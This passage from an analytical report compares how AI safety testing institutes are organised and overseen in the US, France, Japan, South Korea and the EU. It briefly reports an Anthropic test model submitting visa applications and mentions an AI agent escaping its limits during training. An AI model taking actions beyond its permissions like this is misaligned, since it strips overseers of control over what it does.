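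A rule could leave the decision with the secretary but require him to get CAISI's findings in writing and give reasons if he departs from them. In an emergency, he could act first and give the reasons within days. The senators' questions suggest a similar approach. They asked whether companies would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

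## The US centre moves towards the White House, and the dispute over where it belongs

Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the June controls in Congress, said that assessing a model's risks was CAISI's job. By the end of July the centre's director, Chris Fall, had resigned, and the head of NIST now also serves as its acting director. White House officials have taken a growing part in directing the centre's senior staff, though the Commerce Department still houses and funds it.

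### Who gives the centre its instructions

On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. By 12 October the order had changed the centre's name again, from CAISI to CAISSI. There is no sign that the new name brought new duties or powers.

A more important change had started in the spring. According to a report by The Information, relayed by CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation came about six months before October, which would be around April, the month Collin Burns lost the directorship. If that account is right, Lutnick had already offered Cairncross a share in running the centre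 before the reported instruction in June to stop publishing, so Cairncross was not interfering in another department's business. However, the source was a senior Commerce official, who may have preferred to describe a loss of control as an invitation.

The Information also reported the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI.

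In November an Associated Press article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), cited two former government officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials did not want to be named because they feared repercussions for current staff. The article does not identify the office, so this may be a milder form of the October plan or a separate arrangement.

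An official who joins the White House staff has a new boss, but one who stays at Commerce and reports informally to the White House has two, and may have no document that settles which of them prevails. Informal reporting is also hard to trace afterwards. Congress can ask a department for successive drafts of an evaluation, but if somebody suggests a milder conclusion by phone, there may be no record of it.

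Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. The article gives no example of a changed finding. Others thought that closeness to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and pointed instead to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force.

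### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that it would answer to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Five days before the announcement, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and board reviews.

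Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four works in the Commerce Department.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period therefore ends on 12 February 2027. Politico had obtained the charter earlier, and the Croatian broadcaster N1 summarised it in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. The Force must report on the risks of AI, including threats to civil liberties, cyber security, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. It must also review how developers tell the government about breaches,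 hacks and jailbreaks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that it will consider whether the law should require developers to report them.

Neither of these accounts gives CAISI or NIST a role, though they name the NSA, the Pentagon, the health department and several others. The full charter may mention the centre, since a news summary can easily leave out a minor member. But "standards for advanced models" nearly describes the centre's work, and a reader of either account would not learn that the government already has an office for it.

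The charter also lets Wiles extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to another agency. CAISSI, the NSA and Clayton's own office would be obvious candidates to take over some of those functions, and Wiles could choose without asking Congress.

At its first meeting the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". CAISSI has tested models for cyber and biological risks since its first months, but the published accounts of the meeting do not mention whether the council will use its results. Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in June Sacks had called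 the shorter government review "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. He may still produce a fair study, but he starts it with a known opinion about how much testing should be allowed to delay releases.

The members then divided up the work:

- Michael will design a system through which developers give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Kupor will lead a committee on critical infrastructure.
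- Ferguson will lead one on law enforcement and consumer protection.
- Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the White House accord.

They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The same week, they warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force has no penalties of its own to enforce the warning, and Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

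The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will work with Clayton to pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI. Prosecution does not compete directly with testing, but a prosecutor who has to show that a model made a fraud possible needs someone who can reconstruct what the model did. The Justice Department can ask CAISSI for that person or hire its own, and few people in the government have that skill.

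Even so, the centre seems to have work to do. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported in October that the voluntary model reviews were "managed within the Commerce Department" and had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The director of the NSA still formally decides which models need review. In practice, Commerce appears to do much of the work, while other officials make the decisions.

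Curi also described two camps that the Force must reconcile. Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight, including the reviews, while Sacks and Michael worry that it will slow American companies down. Kupor suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. That would make it more urgent to decide where the centre belongs, since banking and energy regulators, for example, would both need model tests and could either share one laboratory or build their own. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained, in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, that nobody yet knew whether the new role included setting safety standards or reviewing models.

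### Six times or eight times

The centre is small compared with its British counterpart, but published estimates of the funding gap differ. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while the Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American one.

Most of the gap comes from the centre's two-year loan. Transformer included half of it in its $15 million for 2026, while the Associated Press counted only the yearly allocation of $10 million. UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.6 times $10 million. The two comparisons are compatible, although 8.6 is closer to nine than eight, so the Associated Press may have used a different exchange rate or an older British budget.

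Six is the better number for what the centre can spend this year, but eight or nine is better for its prospects, because the loan runs out after two years and the centre may have to repay it from later budgets.

Both figures are likely to be out of date soon. The British government promised £120 million in October. If it spreads that money over three years, UK AISI will have about £106 million ($138 million) a year, nearly fourteen times the American allocation.

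Budgets are an imperfect measure of skill. Transformer also found that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the American centre, so it has roughly twice as much money per employee, and it passes some of that on to outside researchers as grants. The American centre can also borrow equipment and experts from the national laboratories through TRAINS, which budget comparisons leave out. Its small budget does limit how many models it can test at once without outside help.

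### Two bills

Two proposals in Congress would change the centre's legal position, and they differ a good deal in ambition.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre and its present tasks into law. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish it or give it a new mission by press release, as Lutnick did in 2025. The House science committee worked through the text in the last week of June. Some members wanted far more money for the centre, but a House rule stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill set the centre's funding at that ceiling, $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

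The bill's sponsors would make the centre permanent before deciding where to put it. The bill also orders a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST, either for another Commerce office or to become a standalone agency within the department.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. It would also authorise $100 million for the centre, which is more than UK AISI's present budget. The centre would license and supervise independent organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

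This would fill a gap in the White House accord. The companies have promised to use an outside auditor, but the administration has not said how it will check that they keep their promises. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Under the draft, it would at least have to choose from a list the centre controls, and the centre could remove a careless auditor from that list.

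An authorisation, however, only allows Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and a separate appropriations law has to provide the funds. The centre could be authorised for $100 million and still receive $10 million.

The draft had not been introduced by the summer. Most Democrats found the provision that would override state AI laws too broad. Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass parts of the draft separately, and according to Transformer, Congress might take up the section on auditors after the midterm elections.

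Those elections produced Democratic majorities, according to Engadget. Neither proposal appears to have become law, and unfinished bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the committees that set the agenda, which makes a bill that broadly overrides state laws look even less likely. A bill to protect the centre from the White House has better prospects in Congress, but Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. Trahan has already criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, as Hindustan Times reported.

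### Staying in the Commerce Department

Lawmakers have discussed several places to put the centre, including the departments of Energy, War and State. Moving it would not by itself oblige anyone to act on its test results, and Congress could create that obligation without moving it. But the centre's location does affect who hires its staff, what other priorities their boss has, and how readily companies hand over their models.

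NIST's main asset is that people trust its measurements. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that some American agencies won freedom to use their own judgment by first earning a reputation for expertise and building a wide network of supporters. NIST has had a century to do this, and companies have little to fear from it because it is a scientific institute with no power over them. Company laboratories and foreign testers can also adopt its methods without appearing to take orders from Washington.

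NIST's reputation with engineers did not protect the centre in 2026, when officials outside the institute removed one director within days and halted publication. Scientists also tend to take the time a good measurement needs, which can be longer than the few days officials took to decide in June.

Making the centre a separate office elsewhere in Commerce would remove one layer of management and give its director direct access to the secretary. The centre could also work more closely with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can restrict a model's export. Kessler, who runs the bureau, already relies on the centre for technical assessment, at least in principle. If the two offices worked together closely, testers could examine an alleged jailbreak before the secretary signed a letter about it.

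Companies might like this arrangement less, because developers share evidence of their models' worst behaviour voluntarily and would have reason to share less if it went straight to the people who can take a model off the market. Commerce also exists to promote American business. Eric Biber (2009), a law professor, argued in *Too Many Things to Do* that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect secondary ones that conflict with its main one. A test that delays a profitable export would create such a conflict, and moving the centre within the department would not change that.

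### The Energy Department or a security agency

The Energy Department's national laboratories already have much of what the centre lacks, including supercomputers, secure buildings, staff with security clearances and long experience with dangerous science. If the centre belonged to the department, testing whether a model can help design a nuclear device would be an internal assignment instead of a favour between agencies. On technical grounds, the department is probably the best alternative to Commerce.

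But the Energy Department is also a partner of the companies, with which it has a supercomputing agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it usually put promotion first. In 1974 Congress split the two functions and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The conflict would be milder for a testing centre without regulatory powers, but its managers would still have to announce bad news about companies whose goodwill the rest of the department needs.

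A security agency such as the NSA already has the intelligence needed for the hardest cyber tests, and it would not struggle to get clearances or money. Its director already decides which models need review, so moving the testers there would put them in the same agency as the person who acts on their results. It would also end the awkward arrangement in which the centre leads only on unclassified tests.

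However, the agency's work gives it a reason to keep some discoveries secret. Suppose testers find that a model can uncover an unknown flaw in widely used software. The software's maker would want to know at once so it could fix it, while an intelligence officer might want to exploit the flaw first. The government has a procedure for deciding such cases, but a civilian tester who routinely reports to the developer does not have the same temptation. The agency's staff might also focus too much on enemies. An AI agent that escapes its limits during a company's own training run has no foreign sponsor, and a security agency may not see it as its problem until the agent attacks somebody.

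Putting the centre in the Pentagon would raise similar questions, since the department buys models and has been in a dispute with one of their developers over how it may use them. The State Department has the diplomats to deal with foreign testing bodies, but no comparable laboratories.

### Closer to the president

The case for the White House rests on the June dispute over Anthropic's models, in which the testers seem to have had little influence. Testers in the White House can correct a mistake while a dispute is still under way. They can also call on several departments at once, which NIST cannot do.

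In *Managing the President's Program* (2002), Andrew Rudalevige found that presidents are more likely to develop policy with their own staff when an issue cuts across several departments. They are more likely to leave it to departments when it is technically complex and the departments have the expertise. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, which may explain why the administration has been trying to bring the experts to the White House instead of doing without them.

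*The Politicized Presidency* (Moe 1985) argues that presidents have good reason to want officials who respond to their wishes, because the public holds them responsible for everything the government does, and that they will often accept less neutral expertise in return. Kratsios and Cairncross have to weigh competition with China against safety, and a tester who reports to them will learn which findings cause difficulty. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the tester may then qualify a result a little more than the evidence warrants, without being told to. The next president may also want new staff, who would need years to build up the same knowledge of how successive models behave.

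Being close to political leaders does not necessarily silence testers. UK AISI also moved closer to the prime minister in July, and Andy Burnham later asked it to publish the warning letter it had sent him. But this was Burnham's choice, and no law would have stopped him from keeping the letter private.

Some of the benefit is available without transferring control. The White House could borrow a few CAISI staff as advisers while the centre's director, at Commerce, remained responsible for the tests and the wording of the results. Jade Leung's two posts in London worked roughly this way. Under the reported American plan, by contrast, the senior officials themselves would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.

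### An independent agency

Congress could instead create an agency outside any department, with duties fixed by statute, a set term for its director, and a requirement to publish what secrecy rules allow. A White House official who wanted to suppress a finding would then have to break the law or persuade the director to break it. David Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) found that agencies insulated from presidential control tend to last longer, and that Congress is more inclined to insulate an agency when Congress and the president are at odds. That condition fits the months after January 2027 fairly well.

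Legal independence gives an agency only limited protection from the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of a powerful consumer agency at will. The reasoning concerned agencies with significant executive power, so it might not cover a body that only tests models, but it would apply more clearly with each power Congress added. Commissions with several members had a stronger legal position, but Trump challenged that too when he dismissed two FTC commissioners in 2025. Although the FTC is independent by statute, its chairman is now also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force and, in that role, reports to the president and his chief of staff.

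The compromises needed to create a new agency can also weaken it. Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that an agency's opponents help to write its founding law and use the chance to make it ineffective. Opponents of AI regulation could accept an independent testing body on condition that it had a tiny budget or could see models only after their release. The new body would also have to renegotiate its access to classified intelligence. It might be left out of the meetings where officials decide what to do about a model, which would be a serious loss for a centre whose main complaint is that nobody has to listen to it.

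The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act avoids most of these difficulties because it leaves the centre in place. It would protect the centre's existence and its list of tasks, but as Transformer describes it, the act would not oblige the secretary, the NSA or the White House to respond when the testers report a danger.

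## France, Japan and South Korea: institutes built from existing agencies

South Korea has already written its AI safety institute into law, as the sponsors of the American bills hope to do with the US centre, but France and Japan have not. All three governments avoided founding a new agency. France asked four existing bodies to cooperate under a shared name. Japan put a small office inside its information-technology agency and a council of ministries above it, and South Korea placed its institute inside a public research laboratory. This gave the new bodies engineers and buildings from the start, but left them dependent on managers who had other work to do.

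### France: four members under one name

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, announced France's institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, shortly before Paris hosted an international summit on AI. According to Indiplomacy, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) leads it alongside the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE). The SGDSN works for the prime minister. It prepares the meetings in which the president and senior ministers decide on defence, and brings ministries together when a threat concerns several of them. The DGE makes industrial policy within the economy ministry.

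The members, as LNE (2025) lists them, are:

- ANSSI, the national cyber-defence agency.
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
- PEReN, a team of data specialists who help the state to regulate digital platforms.
- LNE itself, the national laboratory for measurement and testing.

LNE says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than fifteen years, in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics. Frontier models hardly existed for most of that time, so the figure is better evidence of skill in measurement than of experience with dangerous capabilities.

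Some of these bodies already worked together. In the 2024–25 session, a minister told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE were all contributing to work on cyber and AI threats for France's strategic review. Because ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, its engineers can use their normal chain of command to tell the prime minister's security staff if they find that a model helps attackers. UK AISI had to build such links through shared officials and personal contacts.

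The economy ministry's influence is harder to judge. The ministry wants French AI companies to grow, so a bad test result for one of them would be as awkward for it as a bad result for an American company would be for the US Commerce Department. But companies might be less willing to show their models to an institute run only by security officials. INESIA's four members include neither CNIL, the data-protection authority, nor any body that deals with discrimination, so the institute is better placed to study attacks than unfair treatment.

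### What INESIA cannot do for itself

Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) described INESIA's mission as bringing together existing national specialists. The government did not make INESIA a separate legal entity, so the institute cannot hire anyone, sign a contract or own a computer, and its members have to do these things for it.

This matters most when a company offers access to an unreleased model. One member, say Inria, would have to sign the confidentiality agreement and would probably need the company's consent before engineers at ANSSI or LNE could examine the model. ANSSI might also be unable to share its results with Inria researchers who lack a security clearance, because those results may draw on classified knowledge. MPs who wanted to know what INESIA costs would have to look in the budgets of four members and in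 France 2030, the state investment programme that supports it.

The government did not need a new law for this arrangement, and each member kept the legal powers and trained staff it already had. But the arrangement is easy to end, because a prime minister who lost interest could stop convening the members without anyone losing a job.

In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, had proposed an authority that would rigorously evaluate the performance and risks of the newest systems and help companies manage those risks. It complained that France had fallen behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, and suggested an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step. INESIA resembles that centre more than the full authority, which could have signed agreements with developers in its own name.

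The French government's dossier for the *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) called the institute "a first in Europe" and presented it as a way to build public trust. Britain's institute was more than a year older, so the claim is true only if Britain is left out.

France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the first phase of the national AI strategy had relied on complex interactions between many bodies. The state spent about €1.3 billion on it and did not fully track the money. These findings were not about INESIA, but they show what can go wrong when many bodies share a task, and INESIA also involves several bodies and has no single budget.

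It is difficult to tell whether INESIA's work has influenced a ministry's decisions. Accounts of its founding were written too early to report results, so they cannot show whether a test has since changed a minister's mind. The legal arrangement adds to the difficulty because ANSSI normally publishes security advice under its own name. An outsider who reads new ANSSI guidance on AI may be unable to tell whether it came from joint work or would have appeared without INESIA.

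### Japan: a council above a small office

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. IPA runs national examinations for IT workers and publishes security warnings. It answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency.

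A council of officials sits above the institute, led by Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. J-AISI (2026) counts twelve ministries and agencies in this arrangement, along with five research and technology organisations, one of which is IPA itself. In December 2024 J-AISI (2024) had counted ten ministries. Four of the bodies on the council deal mainly with security:

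- The National Security Secretariat supports the prime minister and senior ministers on defence and foreign policy.
- The National Cybersecurity Office coordinates cyber defence across the government.
- The National Police Agency oversees the country's police forces.
- The Ministry of Defence runs the armed forces.

No intelligence service has its own seat, although the police and the Defence Ministry both have intelligence branches. The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, has no seat either. This is a little surprising, because J-AISI has studied how American financial firms combine AI governance with cyber security and presented the results to the ministries that take part in its work.

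The council reviews government policy on AI safety, and the institute works within that policy. A steering committee, chaired by the institute's director, decides on projects and reports plans and results to the council. When the institute was new, the committee was due to meet monthly, according to the director, Murakami (2024). Staff at IPA do most of the daily work.

Akiko Murakami also has a demanding job as group chief data officer at Sompo Holdings, an insurance company. She probably understands better than most officials what businesses will do with a safety guide, but insurers use AI and may also insure companies that use it, so she has to keep the two roles apart.

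In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI called itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information. It added that its several layers of governance made it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. If a test result contained something that only the Defence Ministry and the cyber office may read, for example, staff could not show it to the whole council. They would have to either write a weaker version for everyone or hold a separate meeting, and the other ministries might then not know what they had missed.

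### What the 2025 law changed

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* explains that Japan lagged in developing and using AI while many of its people worried about the risks, and that the law was meant to address both problems. The law took full effect on 1 September 2025 and created an AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister heads it, and all ministers are members.

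Until then, the most senior body concerned with the institute was a council of officials. Ministers now give the institute instructions through a national AI plan, which they decide on under Article 18 of the law. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. It called for a "fundamental strengthening" of J-AISI, including technical evaluation of models and an immediate increase in staff to about double the existing number.

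In March 2026 the institute had about 30 people, some of them part-time, so the target is about 60. J-AISI estimated the American centre's staff at about 60 and UK AISI's at about 200. Reaching the target may not be easy, because the institute complained of a shortage of AI specialists and of limits on civil servants' pay, and a Cabinet decision to hire more people does not remove either problem.

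The Cabinet revised the plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after adopting it. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* linked the change to rapid technical progress, including the launch of Claude Mythos. The new version called for cooperation with foreign agencies and AI companies to "significantly strengthen" the institute. The government hoped this cooperation would also bring early access to the newest models, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which relayed a Japan Times report.

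Early access would change the institute's work considerably, because so far it has mostly written guides and built tools. In the year to March 2026 it released a free tool for testing AI systems and advice on responding to AI incidents, managing data quality and appointing a chief AI officer. It also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. But in its March report it was still planning to build an environment for testing other people's models, and noted that Britain and the United States were already evaluating models with companies.

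J-AISI's internal organisation suggests that the change has begun. In March it had six teams, covering areas such as standards and the use of AI in business. By July it listed three, one each for planning, security, and evaluation and research.

Article 16 of the AI law also lets the government look into harmful uses of AI, and J-AISI plans to give technical help with cases such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. The law contains no fines, so an inquiry would normally lead to government advice or guidance.

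None of this gives J-AISI a statutory basis. J-AISI attributes its new tasks and staff to the Cabinet's plan and cites no article of the law as establishing the institute. A later Cabinet could leave it out of its plan, and ministers can also give similar work to another body. In November 2026 the government announced a $63 million cyber security package. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*, reported that the package includes a team that will use AI to test for vulnerabilities. J-AISI had planned to assess AI-assisted attacks and defences, so it and the team will need to agree on how to divide the work.

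### How a Japanese guideline reaches the ministries

Japan has a clearer path from the institute to the ministries than France or South Korea. METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued the first *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024, according to Ichikawa's (2025) timeline. The voluntary guidelines describe how AI developers, providers and users can recognise and respond to risks.

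J-AISI and METI jointly run the secretariat of the study group that keeps the guidelines up to date. The secretariat of a Japanese government committee usually prepares the papers and drafts the text, so the role is influential. The study group discusses the revisions, and the ministries announce the new version. Version 1.2 appeared in March 2026, about a year after version 1.1.

This is good evidence that the institute takes part in a decision by two ministries, but how much it contributes is unclear because METI both shares the secretariat and helps approve the result. The guidelines also influence the institute. Under them, developers should check that their training data contains no personal or confidential information, and the institute has cited this passage as a reason for its own work on data quality.

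In March 2025 J-AISI published a summary of known attacks on AI systems, drawn from academic papers. The communications ministry then used it as reference material at the first meeting of its AI Security Subcommittee. The institute has not claimed that the summary changed what officials decided.

These effects are slower and more general than that of UK AISI's Mythos test. J-AISI has written that AI products now change every month or quarter. Companies can still learn good habits from a guideline that takes a year to revise, but they cannot rely on it for timely warnings about a particular model.

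### South Korea: a clause in a statute

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The institute is based in Seongnam, south of Seoul. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gave it a legal basis.

Under Article 12 of the act, as parliament passed it, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety research institute. The article lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks, researching ways to evaluate them, and cooperating with other countries. A minister cannot change this list alone. But because operating the institute is optional, a minister who disliked it could leave it short of staff and money without breaking the law.

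The institute is already short of staff. In September, Kim's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국* (2026) reported that Lee Jeong-heon, a National Assembly member from the ruling Democratic Party, had found that it had only six technical evaluators. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compared this with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, and reported that the Korean institute also had much less money and computing power than its counterparts in those countries and Japan.

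The British figure probably exaggerates the gap, because J-AISI gives about 200 as UK AISI's entire staff. It gives about 60 for the American centre, so 34 evaluators would be a little over half of the staff. The same share in Britain would be about 113, which fits UK AISI's statement that it has more than 100 technical staff. Britain would then have about nineteen times as many evaluators as South Korea, not thirty-three. South Korea's six evaluators are still very few for the work. According to Jung (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, they test the newest Korean and foreign models for risks to cyber security and national security and for what AI agents might do on their own.

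Money is part of the explanation. The science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year and 27.4 billion won on safety and trust, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타* (2026). The safety and trust budget, about $20 million, covers more than the institute. Park (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데*, put the ratio between the two sums at 224 to one. The sums would differ in any country because data centres cost far more than testing teams, but the ministry could hire many more evaluators for a tiny fraction of its infrastructure spending.

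The director, Kim Myung-joo, sees the institute's purpose as broader than testing models. In an interview before its second anniversary (Kim, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작*), he said that people needed somewhere to take the new worries that AI gave them. An institute with six evaluators would find it hard to offer this service to a country of more than 50 million people while also keeping up with frontier models.

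### The science ministry and the intelligence service

The science ministry holds most of the power. It oversees ETRI and carries out the AI Basic Act. Developers of very large models have safety duties under the act and report to the minister, not to the safety institute. The ministry can also get policy advice elsewhere, which leaves the institute mainly as a laboratory. In June 2026 the ministry opened an AI Policy Centre at another public body, the National Information Society Agency, to help with policy, legislation and studies of AI's effects (Kang, 2026, *인공지능정책센터 출범*).

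The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also a deputy prime minister with a strong interest in growth. He said in September that South Korea was in no position to slow AI development and should take responsibility for safety while moving fast. His ministry is revising its guidelines on "high-impact" AI, which covers ten areas such as medical care, hiring, lending and criminal investigation. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish by mid-2027 at the latest.

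The institute's findings would be an obvious source for these guidelines, but *안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (Lee, 2026) describes the government collecting examples of harm itself and does not mention the institute. It is therefore hard to identify a ministry decision based on one of the institute's tests. The ministry has promised new safety measures for December 2026, and if they cite the institute's results, they would be South Korea's first clear example of such a decision.

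The law gives the least guidance on the institute's relations with the National Intelligence Service, which gathers foreign intelligence and handles cyber security for public bodies. The AI Basic Act does not apply to defence and national security. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which advises the president, decided to seek separate legislation for those fields, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*.

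Despite the gap, the institute can still test whether a commercial chatbot could help an attacker, because the chatbot is a civilian product. But, like testers elsewhere, it needs the intelligence service's knowledge to judge the results. Until the new law is in place, the two will probably have to cooperate through informal contacts or a memorandum. Under either arrangement, the service can decide case by case what to share with six evaluators at a research laboratory.

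The committee also set up task forces on superintelligence and national cyber resilience. The superintelligence group works directly under the committee's standing vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, and must propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027. The cyber group has until March to design a way to assess resilience. Both will need technical evidence about advanced models, but OhmyNews does not mention a role for the institute in either.

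### One finding in three capitals

We can compare the three systems by imagining that each institute learns in the same week that a new model can break into hospital networks with little human help.

In Paris, an ANSSI engineer could report the result to her superiors, and the SGDSN could brief the prime minister's office the same day. ANSSI could also warn hospitals directly. This is probably the fastest route of the three, because it stays within one security organisation. But the same officials might decide to tell nobody else, and INESIA's other members could not publish the result if ANSSI had classified it. The speed also depends on the subject. If LNE found that a hospital's AI system gave worse advice to women, the SGDSN, as a security body, would have little reason to take it up.

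In Tokyo, the health ministry, the police and the National Cybersecurity Office already belong to the council, so the health ministry could learn about the problem directly from the testers and ask them questions. But the staff would first have to decide which members may see the details, and several ministries would want a say in any public warning. J-AISI's complaint about slow responses suggests this could take longer than an urgent case allows.

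In South Korea, the institute would first report its finding to the science ministry, which has legal powers over AI developers. The health ministry and the intelligence service would be involved later, because the act gives neither a regular role in the institute's work. Since the institute would be acting within its legal duties, a minister would find it harder to argue that the matter was outside its remit, but could still ignore the finding.

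South Korea's institute has a permanent basis in law but only six evaluators, while Japan's Cabinet has ordered J-AISI to double its staff through a plan it can change at any time. Three countries are too few to prove a rule, and Japan has only set a target so far. But the contrast suggests that an institute's capacity depends more on the interest of senior ministers than on its legal form, at least while that interest lasts. A statute matters more when a government loses interest or turns hostile, as staff at the American centre, which had no statute, found in 2026.

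## The European Union: a regulator without authority over national security

Like the other AI safety bodies, the AI Office in Brussels studies the risks of advanced models, but it is also a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act. A developer risks a large fine if it refuses to show the Office a model, but not if it refuses UK AISI or CAISSI. The EU's member states have kept authority over national security, so the Office has no intelligence service or weapons laboratory of its own and cannot order a national one to help.

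### What the Commission can demand

The Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every developer of one must keep certain documents and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This remit is wider than UK AISI's, which excludes bias, and much wider than the American executive order's cyber benchmark.

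These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers, in rising order of severity:

1. It can request documents and other information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92). The developer must give access, which can extend to source code.
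3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

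An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the developer's right to reply to preliminary findings.

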